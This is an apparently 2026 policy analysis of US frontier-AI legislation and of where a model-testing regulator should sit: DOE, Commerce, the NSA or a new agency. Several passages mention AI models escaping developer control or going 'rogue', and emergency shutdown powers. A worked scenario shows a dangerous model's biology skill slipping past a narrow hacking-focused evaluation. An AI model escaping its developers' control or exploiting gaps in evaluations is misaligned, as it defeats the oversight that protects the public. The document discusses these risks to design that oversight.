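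Safety groups worry more that some developers would escape scrutiny. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. The institute wants audits of every frontier developer, which the July FRONTIER Act would not require. Representative Greg Casar thinks Congress should go much further and ban AI that people cannot control.

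The reception of FRONTIER shows how much support for a bill depends on its design. In April, the Foundation for American Innovation called the plan for DOE testing a disaster, but it found FRONTIER, introduced in July, "unusually promising." The two programmes cover similar companies, but FRONTIER would avoid storing their models in a government laboratory. The foundation's best objection to the DOE plan was that it would store them there.

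### Anthropic's own draft

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would require developers to test their models and have outside evaluators assess them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

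Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would override some state laws, including California's.

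Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, because Commerce stopped Fable 5 with a letter and would have needed a court order under the draft. The commentator Zvi suspected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic wanted to override state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress.

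In comments that Zvi quotes, Bullock was more generous, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. Those powers are also the easiest for a president to use against a disfavoured company, and Anthropic had just lost its products for 19 days. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible answer to that danger, provided the judge can rule within hours, but it does not explain why states should lose their powers as well. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so the dispute is partly about whether its own draft was strong enough.

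On 30 November Amodei published an outline that went further than the leaked bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before training, evaluators with employee-like access, and government power to block unsafe models. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These ideas are much closer to SAFE than to the October draft, but the outline contains no legal text for Congress to vote on.

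### After the midterms

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before it adjourns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency shutdown power. The penalty for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill would not have covered that attack because it excludes incidents during structured tests and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

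A larger bill is unlikely to pass this month. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, allow the government to block models and override state laws. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push a bill through after the election. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a reported proposal from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal.

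In January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even if they all agree, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. If he vetoes a bill, overriding him will take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

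290 − 259 = 31

67 − 56 = 11

Up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would therefore have to vote against the president, which would make a full licensing system hard to pass. An emergency power has a better chance, because Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee handling FRONTIER, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has a separate plan under which NIST would write the safety standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would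 check the safeguards before release. Her plan is similar enough to the three bills that she could combine parts of them with it, and it would keep the work in the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to bring back the Utah bill that the White House helped defeat this year. If several states pass strong laws first, companies may become more willing to accept a demanding federal law in exchange for a single set of rules.

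## Energy, Commerce, NSA or a new agency: comparing the choices

The leading bills would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, but some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI, the government's testing centre, out of Commerce. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that lawmakers had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. They worried that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could sometimes clash with CAISI's work on safety. A bill from the same committee would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce. Transformer did not expect CAISI to move soon.

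The State Department could negotiate testing rules with other governments, but it has no laboratory for testing models. The Department of War matters mainly because it contains the NSA. The table compares DOE, Commerce, the NSA and a new agency as of December 2026.

| | DOE | Commerce | NSA | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Weapons science, with less experience of testing AI | More than 40 model evaluations by May, but few staff | Hacking | None until it hires or takes over staff |
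| Handling secrets | Strong, including nuclear secrets | CAISI leads unclassified tests | Strong | Would have to build or borrow secure sites |
| Legal power over developers | None specific to AI | Export controls | None under the June order | Whatever Congress grants |
| Conflicts of interest | Partner and customer of AI companies | Promotes American industry | Can use hacking models itself | None at first |
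| Independence from the president | Weak | Weak | Weak | Probably weak |
| Openness | Publishes research but not classified results | Published assessments until June | Very little | Whatever Congress requires |
| Speed of hiring | Contractors have some freedom over pay | Slow, with low pay limits | Some special hiring powers | Depends on the law |

Congress would have to create the power to block a dangerous model wherever it put the regulator, so the choice depends mainly on the other tests.

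### The case for DOE

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose DOE for their testing bill, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has pointed to its weapons experts. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, puts the scientific and technical workforce DOE can draw on at about 40,000. CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. These figures overstate DOE's advantage, because most of those 40,000 people have never tested an AI model. But DOE's laboratories already employ warhead designers, whom CAISI would struggle to hire.

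The laboratories can also recruit more easily than most federal offices. The institute puts the 2025 limit on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200, or $250,600 for a few senior posts, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Federal recruits may also have to sell shares in a former employer. Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, which can pay more than the federal scale within limits that DOE approves.

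DOE's capacity in biology is growing too. Skinner reports that the Department of War is working with Lawrence Livermore to develop a computing system called the Digital Biosecurity Forge. The project starts with $30 million in fiscal 2026, twice what CAISI has to spend this year, and could receive $150 million in 2027. The system will give Livermore more computing power for biology, but this does not show that the laboratory can already test a frontier model for biological risks.

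### The Genesis Mission as a conflict of interest

DOE's main difficulty is that it has become a partner and customer of the companies it would judge. Its Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and DOE depends on AI companies for much of the technology.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the first partners. The Department of Energy (2026) reported the first large commitments in July, and FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* breaks down the October pledges.

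| Date | Arrangement | Partners | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Memorandums of understanding | 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None given |
| July 2026 | Computing, AI models, expertise and direct funding | Members of a consortium with 41 outside organisations | More than $800 million |
| October 2026 | AI tools and computing credits | 11 companies, including Nvidia ($1 billion), AMD ($500 million), OpenAI ($200 million), Anthropic and Google | $2.4 billion |

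The two sums probably overlap, since DOE gave a total of $2.5 billion in November. The 24 partners include five of the six companies that signed the September accord with Trump (all but Meta) and all five developers with CAISI testing agreements.

OpenAI's pledge alone is worth 13 times what CAISI can spend this year. Computing credits can cost a company much less than their stated value, and DOE can't use them to pay its testers. But scientists who build their experiments around a company's tools will want to keep using those tools.

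The companies benefit too. According to *White House Orders AI for Science*, government researchers will work with partners including Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI to train models on federal datasets that outsiders cannot normally use. DOE also wants private companies to build data centres and power plants on federal land, and the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* names four sites.

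Even some makers of AI tests are partners. Scale AI, which makes evaluation benchmarks, joined the consortium in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

If Livermore found that OpenAI's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, the energy secretary would have to decide whether to block a product from a company that was supplying $200 million of tools to the department's most prominent programme. The public would have good grounds to doubt a decision in the company's favour, even though the secretary might well decide correctly and the department, as a customer, also has reasons to want safe products.

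#### Would a separate office be enough?

Supporters of DOE could reply that the regulator would be a separate office. DOE already has a model for this in the NNSA, which has its own administrator and budget. The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, runs the science side of the department, so an AI office in the NNSA would not report to him.

This would help, but the two sides are not fully separate. All 17 laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, belong to the Genesis consortium, as do five other NNSA sites. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* quotes Gil as saying he was "responsible and accountable for the success of the mission". The energy secretary, who oversees both Gil and the NNSA, would have to settle any dispute between them.

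The Atomic Energy Commission tried a similar separation in 1961, when it gave its regulatory staff their own director. The director still answered to the commissioners who promoted nuclear power, and Congress split the agency in 1974.

A separate DOE office could probably run honest tests if it had its own budget, barred its staff from Genesis projects and had a legal right to publish its conclusions. Its scientists can report that a model gave dangerous help without deciding what should happen to the company. Someone outside DOE should decide whether to block a release, because the energy secretary has a conflict of interest that reorganizing the department can't remove.

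### Commerce

Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill to make CAISI permanent, wants to keep it in Commerce. He argued in January that no new administration should "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, but wanted it to focus on standards.

Commerce also has a conflict of interest. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, warned that this gave industry a privileged position over academics and civil society. The America First Policy Institute would go further, making CAISI a "front door" through which companies could seek help, including with deregulation. It would be awkward for the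 same staff to help a company remove a rule and also judge whether its model is safe.

Still, this conflict is milder than DOE's. Commerce benefits politically when American AI companies do well, but CAISI does not depend on their donated computers to meet its targets. If Congress moved CAISI to DOE to escape Commerce's promotional mission, it would be putting CAISI in a department that promotes AI more directly.

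CAISI's budget is easier to fix. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, because House rules stopped the committee from going higher. He thinks the centre needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The America First Policy Institute suggests between $50 million and $100 million. A larger budget has support in both parties.

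It is less clear that Commerce still controls its testers. In October the White House was planning to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November its staff were reporting informally to the White House, and it still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

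Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell while the centre is not publishing its assessments. A law that puts the regulator in Commerce would therefore need to specify who supervises it and what it must publish.

### The NSA

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have pushed for security officials to have more say over model testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the June executive order as a win for both men. The NSA is the natural place to judge a model's hacking skill, since its staff know how governments attack computers and can compare the model with secret methods. The Department of War can also hire a limited number of experts outside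 the normal rules and pay them more.

The NSA's narrow focus is a serious weakness. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology could pass the agency's benchmark without anyone examining the more dangerous skill.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to American companies but could be very useful to the NSA, which might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret. The agency's testers would not necessarily hide a danger, but they would be judging a tool that their colleagues might want.

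The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contained a mistake, no outside expert could catch it. A developer could sue over a decision, but the government can ask judges to keep secret evidence out of court.

OpenAI made the case for a civilian evaluator in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It proposed making CAISI permanent, giving it secure computers and having its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release, and developers would publish the findings and their responses. The public would learn much more this way than it could from the NSA.

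But OpenAI's plan is also convenient for OpenAI. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose each evaluation needs six people for 30 days. With 24 testers, CAISI could evaluate four models at once, and a fifth developer that submitted a model in the same month could release it untested. Congress could then weaken the system by underfunding CAISI.

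### A new agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal have proposed new agencies. A new agency would not have partners in the Genesis Mission as Energy does, export targets as Commerce does, or spies as the NSA does. Congress could also give it exactly the powers it needs, though the companies it regulated would still try to influence it.

A new agency can sometimes open quickly, although delay is the usual objection to creating one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over about 1,400 people who were already doing the work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. A new AI agency could take over CAISI in a few months, but it would inherit only 20 to 30 people and would have to recruit the rest of its staff.

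The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives an idea of the cost. It estimates that an expanded CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Over five years, that comes to:

Low: $155 million + 5 × $67 million = $490 million

High: $275 million + 5 × $155 million = $1,050 million

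A full regulator would also need lawyers and inspectors. The cost would be large compared with CAISI's present budget, but even the high estimate is about the same as Nvidia's pledge to Genesis. Hiring the staff would probably be harder than getting the money.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many people who want a new agency picture a commission whose members the president cannot dismiss for an unwelcome decision. The Supreme Court made such a commission much harder to create on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, even though the law creating the FTC allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

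The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had protected commissioners from being removed without cause. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court treated as executive power: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would probably do all three, so the president could remove its commissioners at any time, even if they had fixed terms.

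*Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' fears that presidents could use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission, which Congress created to separate safety from promotion, may therefore be more exposed to a president who wants faster approvals.

The same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI regulator has no such history. The ruling also left room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). A body that tested models by agreement and published the results might qualify. It probably wouldn't qualify if it could force developers to hand over their models, since the Court said an agency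 uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

This is an argument for separating the testers from the regulator. If the testers had no power over companies, Congress might be able to protect them from dismissal and then require the regulator to respond publicly to their findings.

Congress could also require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a decision (a quorum), or a supermajority vote. If a five-member commission needs three members to act and the president fires three, the remaining two cannot make decisions. New releases would stop if each one needs a licence, but if companies can release models unless the commission issues an emergency order, the commission could not stop any release. Congress would have to decide in advance what happens when the commission cannot act.

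#### Claiming broad new powers

The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to claim new powers under old laws. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places *Slaughter* in a line of decisions that limited agencies' use of their own judges and regulation based on unclear statutes. Three of those decisions matter most for an AI regulator.

- In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic or political significance. Deciding which frontier models may go on sale would very likely qualify.
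- In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, without deferring to the agency's reading.
- In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it ruled that people facing fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, so the financial regulator could not impose those fines through its own judges. Large fines for AI developers could raise the same problem.

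If Congress told DOE only to "evaluate" advanced models, the energy secretary could not safely turn that duty into a licensing system. The law would have to define which models it covers and explicitly authorize the agency to block a release. It should also specify the grounds for blocking a model and how a company can appeal. These requirements apply to all four options, although a new agency would have no earlier powers to rely on if its statute were vague.

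### Mixed designs

Congress could divide the work between agencies instead of finding one that meets every requirement. Commerce could hold the legal authority and use DOE's laboratories for work that needs weapons scientists or classified information.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an expanded CAISI takes this approach. CAISI would start by borrowing classified computers from DOE while it built a small, highly secure facility of its own. It might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. Even that is a lot for classified government computing. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East celebrated getting 28 such chips for its classified work. Protecting the models from foreign spies would probably be harder than buying the chips.

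Commerce would need a firm agreement with the laboratories, because DOE could otherwise give its own projects priority. The agreement should reserve staff time in advance, set deadlines and guarantee that Commerce receives the laboratories' full findings. The laboratories would still have their Genesis ties, but they would report facts to Commerce, which would make the decision. Commerce could also ask a second team to repeat a suspicious result.

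Another option is a federally funded research and development centre, which a contractor runs for the government, as with DOE's weapons laboratories and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for Commerce. Its staff could range from a few dozen researchers to about 700 people, the size of an existing software centre that costs about $130 million a year.

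The main benefit of a research centre is in hiring, because it could pay more than the government does, though it still couldn't match the largest packages. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal pay limit, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. The president also couldn't fire the centre's scientists directly, but officials could cut its funding or let its contract lapse. Recent centres have taken 12 to 18 months to set up, which is slow given how quickly AI changes.

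The federation has also suggested using existing centres to check the NSA's work. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But all of the federation's four examples are defence-related, and one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' communications and computing centre, would be a poor choice for an independent check because the NSA sponsors it.

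### One dangerous model in each design

Suppose the president signs a law on 1 March 2027 that requires developers to submit frontier models 30 days before release and allows the regulator to block them. A developer submits a model on 2 August and plans to release it on 1 September. The model can break into a well-defended hospital network by itself. It can also help a biology graduate solve the practical problems of producing a dangerous virus, but only over a long conversation that the developer's tests did not cover.

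| Design | Hacking skill | Biology skill | Likely result on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Finds it | Finds it | Depends on whether the energy secretary will block a partner's product |
| Commerce alone | Finds it | Suspects it but cannot confirm it in time | Commerce blocks the model for its hacking skill, but may clear it later without resolving the biology |
| NSA | Finds it within days | Misses it | The NSA holds the model until the developer improves its hacking safeguards |
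| New agency that recruits from scratch | Not open yet | Not open yet | The developer releases the model |
| Commerce with DOE and NSA testers | The NSA finds it | Livermore finds it | Commerce blocks the model for both reasons |
| New research centre | Not open yet | Not open yet | The outcome depends on what Commerce can do without the centre |

These are informed guesses, since nobody has run such a system. They assume that Livermore can spare its biologists and that each team tries long conversations as well as single questions. A new agency that took over CAISI's staff could open by August, but it would have the same trouble with biology as Commerce alone. A new research centre would probably open between March and September 2028, in time for the developer's later models.

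The NSA result is the most worrying of the cases where a regulator is operating, because everyone would think the system had worked. The NSA would find a real hacking danger and the developer would fix it. The model would then go on sale with its biology skill intact and the government's apparent approval. Commerce could make the same mistake if it treated the hacking problem as the only reason for the delay.

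The mixed design could still fail if the teams worked entirely separately. NSA staff would test the model's hacking skills and Livermore's biologists would test its biology skills, but both teams might fail to check whether it could combine the two, such as by hacking a laboratory supplier to get around its customer checks. Commerce would need enough experts of its own to notice that gap and order a joint test.
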